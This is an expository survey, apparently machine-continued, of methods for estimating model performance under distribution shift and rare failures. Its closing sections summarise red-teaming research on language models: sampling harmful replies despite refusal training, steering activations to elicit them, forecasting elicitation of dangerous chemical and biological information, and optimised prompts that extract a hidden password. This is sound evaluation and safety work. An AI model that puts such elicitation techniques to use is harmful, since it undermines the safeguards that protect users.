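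Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found in a preregistered study that language models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 leading models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its confidence accordingly. An operator who averaged these stated confidences would probably overestimate the models' accuracy.

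A model's outputs on unlabelled data may still help predict its performance. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) studies 316 prediction tasks on 31 tabular datasets and reports that the spread of a model's predictions is a strong signal of how well it will do. This can help someone choose which tasks to give a model, a decision that requires less precision than forecasting an error rate.

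Real shifts may also break several assumptions at once. Images collected during use might be darker both because more of them show the road at night and because some lenses are dirty. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* notes that most research on performance estimation makes strong assumptions about the source of a change, and it addresses population changes and data faults that occur together.

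### Clipping the weights

If large weights make an estimate erratic, the tester can *clip* them, replacing every weight above some maximum $\tau$ with $\tau$. This reduces the variance but also changes what she is estimating. If she clips the night weight at 10 and rescales the weights to average 1, the night images count for one sixth of the total instead of half. Her estimate is now 5.0%, give or take 1.3 points. The true value of 11% is far outside that range, even though the effective sample size has risen from 396 to about 2,870.

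Clipping the weights at a higher limit adds less bias but also removes less random error. With a limit of 45, the average estimate is 10.5%, and the typical error, counting both bias and chance, falls from 2.0 points to 1.95. The improvement is small because the large weights in this example are correct.

Clipping is more useful when errors make a few weights far too large, as can happen when the weights come from a classifier. Elvira and Martino also describe a method that stabilises the largest weights by fitting a curve to them, so the tester doesn't have to pick a single cut-off. Neither method adds information about night images.

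### Collecting the missing cases

The direct remedy is to label more of the scarce cases. If the tester can find night images by their timestamps, she needs to label about 1,440 more of them to bring the error down to 1 point, instead of the 144,000 more images that ordinary sampling would require. She then estimates the night and day rates separately and combines them in the proportions expected in use.

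She should collect the most images where the loss varies most and where the shifted distribution puts the most weight. If she has no labeled images yet, she needs at least about 2,800 to estimate the expected loss under the half-night mix to within 1 point, with nearly three quarters of them showing the road at night. Errors are rare by day, so fewer day images are enough.

If she already has images from actual use, she can label a random sample of them. About 245 would match the precision she got from weighting all 10,000 test images, and about 3,760 would bring the error down to 1 point. This takes somewhat more labels than targeted collection, but it needs no weights and works even if the relation between input and answer has changed. However, she has to wait until the system or its cameras are in use, and repeat the work whenever the mix changes.

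Targeted collection can start earlier, but it relies on knowing what to target. If the new night images differ from those encountered in use, the estimate will be for the wrong distribution, however precise it is. The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features, such as night, rain and a dirty lens, make 1,024 combinations, and 1,540 images for each would come to almost 1.6 million. The tester therefore has to choose which combinations to label images for.

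## Finding the worst subpopulation in existing test data

The tester needs a forecast of the mix of images in use to collect or weight test images to match it. Without a forecast, she can limit how far the mix may shift and look for the highest expected loss within that limit. She can use the retained share $s$ as the limit by considering every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $s$ of the test population and reporting the highest average loss among them.

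Suppose the test population contains three kinds of case:

| Kind | Share of the population | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% |
| B | 15% | 10% |
| C | 80% | 2% |

The average error is 4.6%. The worst 10% of the population consists of all of A and a third of B, and its error is 20%. The worst 20% is A and B together, with an error of 15%. If only the proportions of the three kinds change, and no kind becomes more than ten times as common, the expected loss in use can't exceed 20%.

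She can't find the worst 10% by picking out the cases that the model got wrong. The errors make up 4.6% of the population, so a tenth that contained all of them would have an error rate of 46%. But this tenth is selected by the model's mistakes, more than a third of which come from kind C, where the model is right 98% of the time. No season or camera produces only the images that the model misreads. The 46% is the average loss divided by $s$, a very loose upper limit that applies when a shift can single out individual cases.

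The tester therefore has to rank cases by their conditional risk $\mu(Z)$, the average loss among cases with the same features $Z$. The *worst-subpopulation loss* is

$$W_s = \max_Q \mathbb{E}_Q[\mu(Z)]$$

where $Q$ runs over all subpopulations, chosen by $Z$, with a share of at least $s$. There are usually infinitely many of these, but Li and colleagues use a standard result that replaces them with a search for one number:

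$$W_s = \min_\eta\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,\,0)]\right\}$$

The best $\eta$ is the threshold that separates the worst share $s$ from the rest. In the example with $s$ = 10%, the threshold is kind B's error, 10%. Only kind A has a higher error, by 20 points, so the formula gives 10% + (0.05 × 20%)/0.1 = 20%.

### Estimating the loss step by step

In real data, the tester sees whether the model got each case wrong, but she never sees the conditional risk. If $Z$ were only night or day, she could average the losses in each group. With location, brightness, weather and time of day, almost every image has its own combination of features, so she has to fit the conditional risk with a second model. Li and colleagues proceed as follows:

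1. Split the test cases into, say, five parts and set one aside.
2. On the other four parts, fit a model that predicts the loss from the features. Any machine-learning method that minimises squared error will do.
3. Find the threshold that a share $s$ of these predictions exceed. This step needs no labels.
4. On the part set aside, average the predictions for the worst share $s$ of cases.
5. Correct this average with the observed losses. For each case above the threshold, take the observed loss minus the predicted loss, add up these differences, and divide by $s$ times the number of cases in the part.
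6. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the five results.

The correction matters because fitted models tend to pull extreme values towards the average. Suppose the second model predicts errors of 24%, 9% and 2.5% for the three kinds instead of 30%, 10% and 2%. The average prediction for the worst 10% is then 16.5%. The observed losses exceed the predictions by 6 points in A and 1 point in B, or 3.5 points on average. Adding 3.5 points to 16.5% gives the correct 20%.

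If exactly a share $s$ of the cases set aside lies above the threshold, the corrected estimate is the average observed loss of those cases. The second model affects the result only through its ranking. Small ranking mistakes near the threshold add little error, because the cases that swap places have almost the same risk. Li and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ test cases, even if the fitted risk improves more slowly, provided the largest error in the fitted risk shrinks faster than $1/n^{1/3}$.

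Large ranking mistakes, however, can make the estimate too low. If the second model can't distinguish A from B, it picks 10% of the population at random from the two, and the corrected estimate is 15% instead of 20%. A poor ranking can't make the estimate too high on average, because no selection of that size has a higher true risk than the worst one. As with the search for rotations, the tester may miss the worst case and report too low a loss.

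A small $s$ also makes the estimate less precise. By Li and colleagues' variance formula, 10,000 test cases from the example would give the error of the worst 10% to within about 2.5 points, but the error of the worst 1% only to within 9 points, because that group contains only about 100 cases. Their guarantees for finite samples get looser in proportion to $1/s$. Subbaswamy and colleagues add that a second model with strong smoothing may miss a rare region of high loss entirely, so the estimate can be too low.

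### The smallest acceptable share

It may be hard to choose $s$. One option is to set it to the share of the data made up by a group that matters. Li and colleagues tested four models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and considered protecting patients aged 50 or older of every race. The smallest such group made up 5% of the data, so they examined the worst 5%. The models' squared error there was up to six times the average.

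Another option is to fix the highest acceptable loss $\bar\ell$ and find the smallest share that meets it:

$$s^* = \inf\{s : W_s \le \bar\ell\}$$

Li and colleagues call $s^*$ a *certificate of robustness*, and a smaller value is better. In the example with three kinds of case, an error limit of 10% gives $s^*$ = 32.5%. Every subpopulation that makes up at least 32.5% of the test population meets the limit, and at least one smaller subpopulation doesn't. A second classifier with an error of 5% on all three kinds would have a slightly higher average error but an $s^*$ of 0.

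Unlike a certificate for rotations, this $s^*$ is only an estimate from a sample. Li and colleagues also compute it from the fitted risk without the correction in step 5. With the predictions of 24%, 9% and 2.5%, this gives an $s^*$ of about 27% instead of 32.5%, which makes the classifier look safer than it is.

One test of the worst-subpopulation loss used FMoW, a dataset of satellite images with 62 classes of building and land use. The aim was to find out whether images taken up to 2013 could be used to predict which of four classifiers would work best on images from 2016 to 2018. Three of the classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, adapts a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The loss in this table is cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives the correct class a low probability.

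| Model | Accuracy to 2013 | Loss to 2013 | Accuracy 2016–18 | Loss 2016–18 | Accuracy, Africa 2016–18 | Loss, Africa 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

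On the older images, the DenseNet with invariant training, a method meant to make a classifier rely on patterns that hold across different conditions, had a lower average loss than CLIP WiSE-FT. But its worst-subpopulation loss was higher, and the gap widened as $s$ shrank. CLIP WiSE-FT did better on the newer images, especially in Africa, which confirmed the worst-subpopulation ranking.

That result is encouraging, but it is only one correct choice among four models, and Li and colleagues had included CLIP because earlier work had already found it robust. The newer images aren't a subpopulation of the older ones, so the score was useful in a case its guarantee doesn't cover.

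### Letting only some features shift

The worst of all subpopulations may differ from the test data in features that will not change in use. Suppose a hospital wants to know how a diagnostic model would perform if doctors ordered a certain laboratory test more or less often. The worst subpopulation might have much older patients as well as different test orders. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore let the tester name features whose distribution must stay fixed and features that may shift. Their procedure takes the worst share $s$ of each group of patients with the same values of the fixed features.

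For example, suppose half the patients are old and half are young, and doctors test 20% of each group. The model's error is 20% for tested old patients and 5% for untested ones, and 10% and 2% for young patients. With no restriction, the worst 40% of patients have an average error of 10%, but three quarters of those patients are old. With the age mix fixed, the subpopulation consists of the worst 40% of old patients (12.5% error) and the worst 40% of young patients (6% error). Its average error is 9.25%, half its patients are still old, and the share tested has risen from 20% to 50%.

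The estimator follows the same steps, except that the threshold now depends on the fixed features, so the tester has to fit it too. When the features take only a few values, many cases share the same predicted loss, and the threshold may fall exactly on that value. Subbaswamy and colleagues break such ties by adding a little random noise to the predictions.

The two groups disagree about which threshold to use when averaging the predictions on the part set aside. Li and colleagues recompute it on that part, while Subbaswamy and colleagues carry it over from the other parts. Li and colleagues argue that the proof for carrying it over is wrong and that the resulting estimate doesn't appear to be free of the bias the method is meant to remove. Even if the proof is wrong, a small error in the threshold should have little effect on the estimate, because the correct threshold minimises the formula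 for $W_s$ and the formula is therefore almost flat around it.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested their method on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They estimated its worst-subpopulation accuracy from 10,000 emergency patients at Hospital A, holding demographics and disease status fixed and letting only test orders shift. Hospital B had similar patients, but its doctors ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at Hospital A. In Hospital A's data, the worst subpopulation had the same 23% ordering rate when its share of the data was $s$ = 0.39. The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A, and its accuracy at Hospital B was close to the estimate for that share, well inside the 95% confidence interval.

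This is a plausibility check, because matching the average ordering rate doesn't ensure that Hospital B falls within the limit. At $s$ = 0.39, the limit allows any combination of age, disease and test order to become at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6, times as common within its group, and ordering could have risen by a larger factor for some patients.

Accuracy can also hide a model's failures here. Only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, and the method holds that proportion fixed, so a model that never reported sepsis would score 97.9% in every subpopulation and look perfectly stable.

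The worst subpopulations still helped identify the kind of hospital where the model could do poorly. The smaller the subpopulation, the less test orders had to do with whether the patient had sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. A second model, which they had trained to withstand such changes, did better on its worst subpopulations than the first model did on its worst. The difference was significant when the subpopulation was 10% or less of the test data.

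### Bounded changes in a parameter

A share $s$ can be hard to translate into a realistic change. Thams and colleagues give an example in which doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. At a moderate-sounding share of 20%, the worst subpopulation is again a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, because 20% is below 27%.

"Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets" proposes describing the shift by a parameter $\delta$ and limiting its size. For test orders, $\delta$ is added to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that a doctor orders the test and the chance that she doesn't. With $\delta = 1$, the ordering rate rises from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones. The tester can also give each group its own $\delta$, or shift several features at once. A *parametric robustness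 set* contains all the distributions that can be reached with $\|\delta\| \le \lambda$, and the tester looks for the one with the highest expected loss.

For a given $\delta$, the density ratio follows from the formula for the shift, so an evaluator can estimate the loss by importance weighting. To find the worst $\delta$, the evaluator has to compare many such estimates. These vary a lot when the weights are large, so the search tends to settle on a shift whose estimated loss is high by chance. The weighted loss can also have several peaks, and the search can get stuck at one that isn't the highest.

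Thams and colleagues avoid both problems with a second-order approximation around the test distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\text{loss}] \approx \mathbb{E}_P[\text{loss}] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

The vector $g$ describes how fast the loss starts to change as $\delta$ moves away from 0, and the matrix $H$ describes how that rate changes. Both come from the test data without density ratios. For a single yes-or-no feature $O$ and a constant shift in its log-odds, $g$ is the average covariance between the loss and $O$ among cases with the same values of the features that $O$ depends on. $H$ is the same average covariance with $(O - \mathbb{E}[O])^2$ in place of $O$, where the expectation is also taken among those cases. Efficient algorithms can find a quadratic's highest point within $\|\delta\| \le \lambda$, even though it too can have more than one peak.

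Suppose doctors test 20% of patients, and the model's error is 20% with a test and 5% without, or 8% on average. Then $g$ is 2.4 points and $H$ is 1.44 points. This is how the approximation compares with the true error as the log-odds of testing rise:

| Shift $\delta$ | Patients tested | True error | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 40% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 83% | 17.5% | 21.7% |
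| 5 | 97% | 19.6% | 38.0% |

The approximation is almost exact for the small shift. For larger shifts the true error flattens out, which a quadratic can't follow. By $\delta$ = 3 the approximation has already passed 20%, which the true error can't exceed even if doctors test everyone. Thams and colleagues prove a bound on the approximation error that grows with $\|\delta\|^2$ and with how much the covariances in $H$ change as the shift goes from 0 to $\delta$. Their method is therefore meant for small shifts.

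They compared the two ways of searching on a classifier that guesses gender from artificial images of faces. An image generator produced the faces from attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick, so the researchers could create new images for any shift in these attributes and measure the true accuracy. The shift had 31 parameters and a limit of $\lambda$ = 2. These are averages over 100 simulated test sets:

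| Search | Predicted accuracy | True accuracy | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original mix) | – | 91.2% | – |
| Second-order approximation | 86.3% | 87.4% | 0.01 s |
| Importance weighting | 82.1% | 88.9% | 2.14 s |

The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96 of the 100 runs. Importance weighting predicted a lower accuracy, but the shift it found was milder and its prediction was almost 7 points too low. When Thams and colleagues used the weights only to evaluate the approximation's shift, they again predicted 86.3%. Most of weighting's error therefore comes from searching and evaluating on the same data. A tester who prefers weighting could search on one half of her cases and evaluate on the other, as with repeated runs of a reworded question.

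The shifts found this way are easy to describe to someone who knows the setting. In a typical shift, the chance that an older woman is bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the chance that a young woman wears lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. Someone still has to decide whether changes of this size are plausible and choose $\lambda$ accordingly. The tester also needs a record of every attribute that might shift, and the method assumes that faces with a given set of attributes look the same after the shift as before it.

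### When the loss depends on a decision

All these methods average a loss over separate cases. But organisations often use predictions to share out something scarce, and then what matters is who gets it. Suppose a programme has 10 places for 100 people, 5 of whom need help. If the model ranks those 5 in its top 10, they all get places, however inaccurate its individual predictions are.

*Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) measures loss by how far an allocation falls short of the best one possible with perfect knowledge. Its example is an emergency room with a limited supply of a treatment. Some patients have outcomes that are hard to predict but almost never need the treatment. Others are easier to predict but differ greatly in how much they need it. A search for the lowest accuracy selects the first group, for whom nearly any allocation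 is fine. Allocation is much harder when most patients come from the second group.

With such a loss, the tester can't rank people by conditional risk and average over the tail, because each person's effect on the allocation depends on who else is present. People also arrive in related groups. For example, when one patient has a respiratory infection, other patients that day are more likely to have one too. Ren and colleagues let the shift change both which groups are common and which people are common within each group. They use an approximate algorithm to search for the worst combination. On small problems with eight people per group, it usually reached more than 80% of the loss that a standard solver found, and always more than 60%.

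Ren and colleagues tested this on US census data, with each state as a group. In one task, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. A programme had a fixed number of places, and the loss depended on how many went to people with low incomes. The shift that was worst for accuracy produced only 14% of the allocation loss they found when they searched for the worst allocation directly, so a tester who relied on it would have greatly underestimated the possible harm.

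### Features and cases that the data lack

The worst-subpopulation loss depends heavily on which features the tester has. In the example with three kinds of case, suppose the only difference between A and B is that the camera lens was dirty in A, and nobody recorded this. The tester then sees A and B as one kind with a share of 20% and an error of 15%, so the worst 10% appears to have an error of 15% instead of 20%. If she can't tell any of the kinds apart, every subpopulation appears to have the average error of 4.6%, and the classifier looks perfectly robust.

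Adding features can raise the true worst-subpopulation loss but never lower it, because it allows more subpopulations. This often matters in practice. In the warfarin data, error differed much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone, and the same was true of region and year in the satellite images. But extra features make the conditional risk harder to fit. Two scores are comparable only if the testers used the same features and the same $s$.

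The features that define a subpopulation can include the correct answer, so that the search also covers shifts that make some classes more common. Li and colleagues found that including it made the worst-subpopulation loss of the satellite classifiers much higher. Kim and colleagues tested TabPFN, a *tabular foundation model*, which learns from many tables in advance and then makes predictions for a new one. They used five datasets, with groups that combined the correct answer with a feature such as sex. TabPFN's accuracy averaged 73.75% over all the groups but was only 47.94% on the worst. Some of that gap may arise because the model rarely predicts the less common answer.

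To remedy this, they cluster similar cases with the same answer into groups, then adjust 0.016% of the model's parameters to reduce the worst group's loss. This raised worst-group accuracy to 72.57% and mean group accuracy to 79.31%. Such gains aren't guaranteed. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* that training for the worst group of patients rarely beat standard training on health records. TabPFN's score is also simpler than $W_s$, because it covers four groups per feature rather than every subpopulation above a given size.

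All the tester's subpopulations are parts of the population that supplied the test data, no matter how many features she has. If that population has no night images, even a low worst-subpopulation loss sets no limit on the error under the half-night mix.

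## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test set

A test set can cover every kind of case and still contain no failures if the model fails rarely enough. Suppose a model gets all 3,000 independent test cases right. As in the random search for failing variations, a tester needs about $3/p$ tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate $p$. She can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. In general, $n$ tests without a failure give an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate, which we can call the *zero-failure bound*.

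The limit applies only to the sampled distribution. If the cases are road images and 1% were taken at night, a failure rate of 0.1% could mean that the model fails on 10% of night images and never fails by day. If half the images were taken at night, it would fail 5% of the time, or 50,000 times in a million uses.

Running more tests lowers the limit, but the number of tests needed soon becomes impractical. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a hypothetical car company that judges one crash to outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the zero-failure bound, the company would need about 300 million test miles without a crash to be confident that the car is worth deploying.

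### Steering tests towards likely failures

A tester needs far fewer runs if she can guess which cases are likely to fail. Uesato and colleagues trained a *failure predictor*, a small network that estimates the chance of failure from the starting conditions. They tried it on a simulated racing car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid robot that must stay on its feet. The starting conditions were the shape of the track for the car and the initial pose for the robot.

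The robot fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and its training had taken fewer than 300,000. Collecting enough falls to train a predictor would therefore have taken longer than training the robot. The predictor instead learned from records of the robot's earlier training, when it fell more often. This works only if the earlier, weaker versions of the robot fail in similar situations to the finished one.

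To find a failure, the method draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the system only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the system fails. Estimating the failure rate requires a wider sample, so the method draws starting conditions at random and keeps each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. This over-represents risky conditions, and the method weights the failures to correct for that. If the predictions are exact, the square root gives the most precise estimate.

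These are the numbers of episodes needed, with and without the predictor, to find a failure and to estimate the failure rate. The numbers for finding a failure are medians over five trained systems. The estimated rate has to be within a factor of 3 of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | System | Random testing | With predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Car | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
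| Find one failure | Robot | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the rate | Car | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Estimate the rate | Robot | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The savings are much smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure, because a search can concentrate on one kind of failure, while an estimate has to include all of them. Suppose one starting condition in 10,000 is a steep slope and another is a patch of ice, and the robot always falls on either. The true failure rate is 2 in 10,000. The predictor gives the slope a risk of 1, but treats ice like any other ground and gives it a risk of 1 in 10,000.

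A search finds a fall on the slope almost immediately. For the estimate, the method keeps every slope but only 1% of everything else, including ice. A test of 1,000 episodes then includes about 10 falls on slopes, each with a small weight, and has a 90% chance of including no ice. Without ice, the estimated rate is about 1 in 10,000, half the true value. If one patch of ice appears, that fall has 100 times the weight of a fall on a slope, and the estimate jumps to about 11 in 10,000. The estimate is therefore accurate only when averaged over many tests.

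As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the guided method and using the random result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. But if random testing finds no failures, the tester still relies on the predictor to detect every important kind of failure.

### Rare inputs to a language model

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simplified version of the problem. It estimates how often a model will choose one particular token next when the input is a random string of tokens drawn from a known distribution. The model always picks its highest-scoring token, so only the input is random.

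The researchers tested three small models, with one, two and four layers, on eight input distributions, including random English words and fragments of computer code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities of its output tokens. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and gave each estimation method about 65,000 model runs, too few for random testing to find most of the targets even once.

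Two of the methods oversample inputs that favour the target token, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The simpler one calculates how much each possible input token raises the target's score on average, and makes the helpful tokens more common at each position. The other takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

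The other two methods don't need to find an input that produces the target token. One measures, on random inputs, the gap between the target's score and the highest score of any token, fits a normal distribution to these gaps, and calculates how often the target would score highest. The other records the model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network, just before it scores the tokens. It splits each set of activations into a part along one important direction and a remainder, then combines each part with every remainder. This turns 65,000 real inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

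The loss in this comparison is $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, where $p$ is the true probability and $q$ is the estimate. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The constant guess represents random testing, which would nearly always report zero.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
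| Normal distribution fitted to the gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Sampling, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Sampling by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Sampling did best, with a loss of 1.48, but an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high would get the same loss. The comparison also makes all the methods look better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A tester with a new model wouldn't have those probabilities.

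The activation methods are still interesting because sampling doesn't work if nobody can find an input that causes a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a code that looks random. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to work out by treating the output as random.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a similar calculation for a model that causes a catastrophe only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. If they are not independent, and one unusual kind of input activates all 20 together, the probability could be as high as 1%.

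When Wu and Hilton gave the recombination method many more samples in their experiments, it improved but levelled off at a worse result than sampling, so its error came from treating the two parts as independent. The Alignment Research Center proposes modelling the distribution of activations one layer at a time, from input to output, but reports that this kind of approach had not beaten sampling in its experiments.

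These estimates could help with distribution shift if the tester chooses, as Wu and Hilton suggest, an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in use. If no input is more than a million times as likely in use as under the broad distribution, the failure rate in use is at most a million times the rate under the broad distribution. To show that the rate in use is below 0.1%, the tester would have to show that the rate under the broad distribution is below 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton's experiments covered probabilities that small, but only for single output tokens, in small models, with input tokens drawn independently.

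### Rare outputs from the same request

A language model's replies are partly random, so a failure can also be rare among replies to the same request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful reply when the model always chose its most probable token, and the share that produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 random replies.

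| Model | One most-probable reply | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the replies, and even a very accurate judge could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the tested model always refused. Some of the difference between models could therefore come from how often the judge wrongly flags their refusals.

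Making 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful reply by sampling from an unsafe version of the model:

1. Compare the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add the average difference back in while the model writes. This makes harmful replies more likely.
2. Keep the unsafe version close to the original, by blending the two models' probabilities or by letting the original take over after the first few tokens.
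3. Use some of the requests to choose the strength of the change, the blend and the point of takeover.
4. Sample replies from the unsafe version and have the judge mark them.
5. Weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, and average over all the replies.

Suppose half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and each is 5,000 times as likely from that version as from the original. The estimated probability of a harmful reply from the original is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of that size, whereas 500 replies drawn from the original would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful one. Overall, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

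The estimates were checked against 10,000 ordinary replies per request, which is too few to confirm probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. The method also has the same weakness as a failure predictor. If the original model gives a kind of harmful reply that the unsafe version rarely produces, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk across all the ways people might word the request.

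### Forecasting the worst cases from near misses

These probabilities also contain information about requests that nobody has tested. If a model refuses every time in a test, a record of successes and failures can't distinguish a request that would succeed once in 10,000 tries from one that would succeed once in a trillion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the probabilities, which do distinguish them, to forecast how bad the worst request will be among many more requests than they test.

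They call the chance that a request produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*, $p$. After measuring it for each test request, they convert it to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

They then take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, suggests that these points will often lie close to a straight line. They fit a line to the points and extend it to rarer requests.

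For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in $10^6$ and the top 0.1% of at least 1 in $10^4$. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the requests are ten times rarer. If the points lie on a straight line, each further tenfold increase in rarity reduces the exponent by a third of its current value. The exponent is then 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000, which gives elicitation probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

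Unlike with the 0/1 loss, the maximum over all inputs is informative here because a request's probability of getting a harmful reply can be far below 1, and the highest such probability grows gradually with the number of requests. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one reply will be harmful, which can be high even if each request is very unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63%.

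The tests used generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

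In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, because calculating the probability of a given sentence takes only one run of the model. A model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled only 100 to 500 replies per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key term. The average error was still only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

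The largest deployments in these experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation. Extending the line to billions of requests would go much further beyond the data. The evaluation and deployment requests also came from the same source, so only their number differed.

### When the evaluation lacks a rare kind of request

Forecasts can be much worse on requests from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested 11 models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Their forecasts of the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word were too low for all 11 models.

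They trace the error to several causes. The few highest scores in an evaluation are noisy, which usually makes the forecast too high. The true scores may also follow a curve instead of a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. But if real use includes a rare, riskier kind of request that the evaluation lacks, the line describes only the ordinary requests, and the forecast can be far too low.

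In an experiment designed to show this, a system prompt gives the model a password and an instruction never to reveal it, and each user prompt is an attempt to extract it. The researchers optimised 0.32% of the prompts to be especially effective. An evaluation of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. No way of drawing the line can solve this problem if scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about scores on the optimised ones.

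Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. They randomly split a large set of prompts into a small group that represents the evaluation and a large one that represents deployment. They forecast the highest scores in the large group from the small one, adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error, and repeat with new splits. Training could also make the forecast accurate by making the model riskier. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment meant to raise a prompt's score.

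On passwords held out from training, this version reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. Training the model only to avoid leaks reduced the risk about as much but reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6, so making the model safer doesn't explain most of the improvement in the forecast. The result was less clear in a simulated maze with rare traps, where the method reduced the squared error 14-fold and ordinary training to reach the goal reduced it 15-fold.

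In the first runs on the WildChat prompts, training ruined the models' replies. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible avoided this and reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by a little under half. The forecast still got worse for 7 of the 40 held-out sets of prompts.

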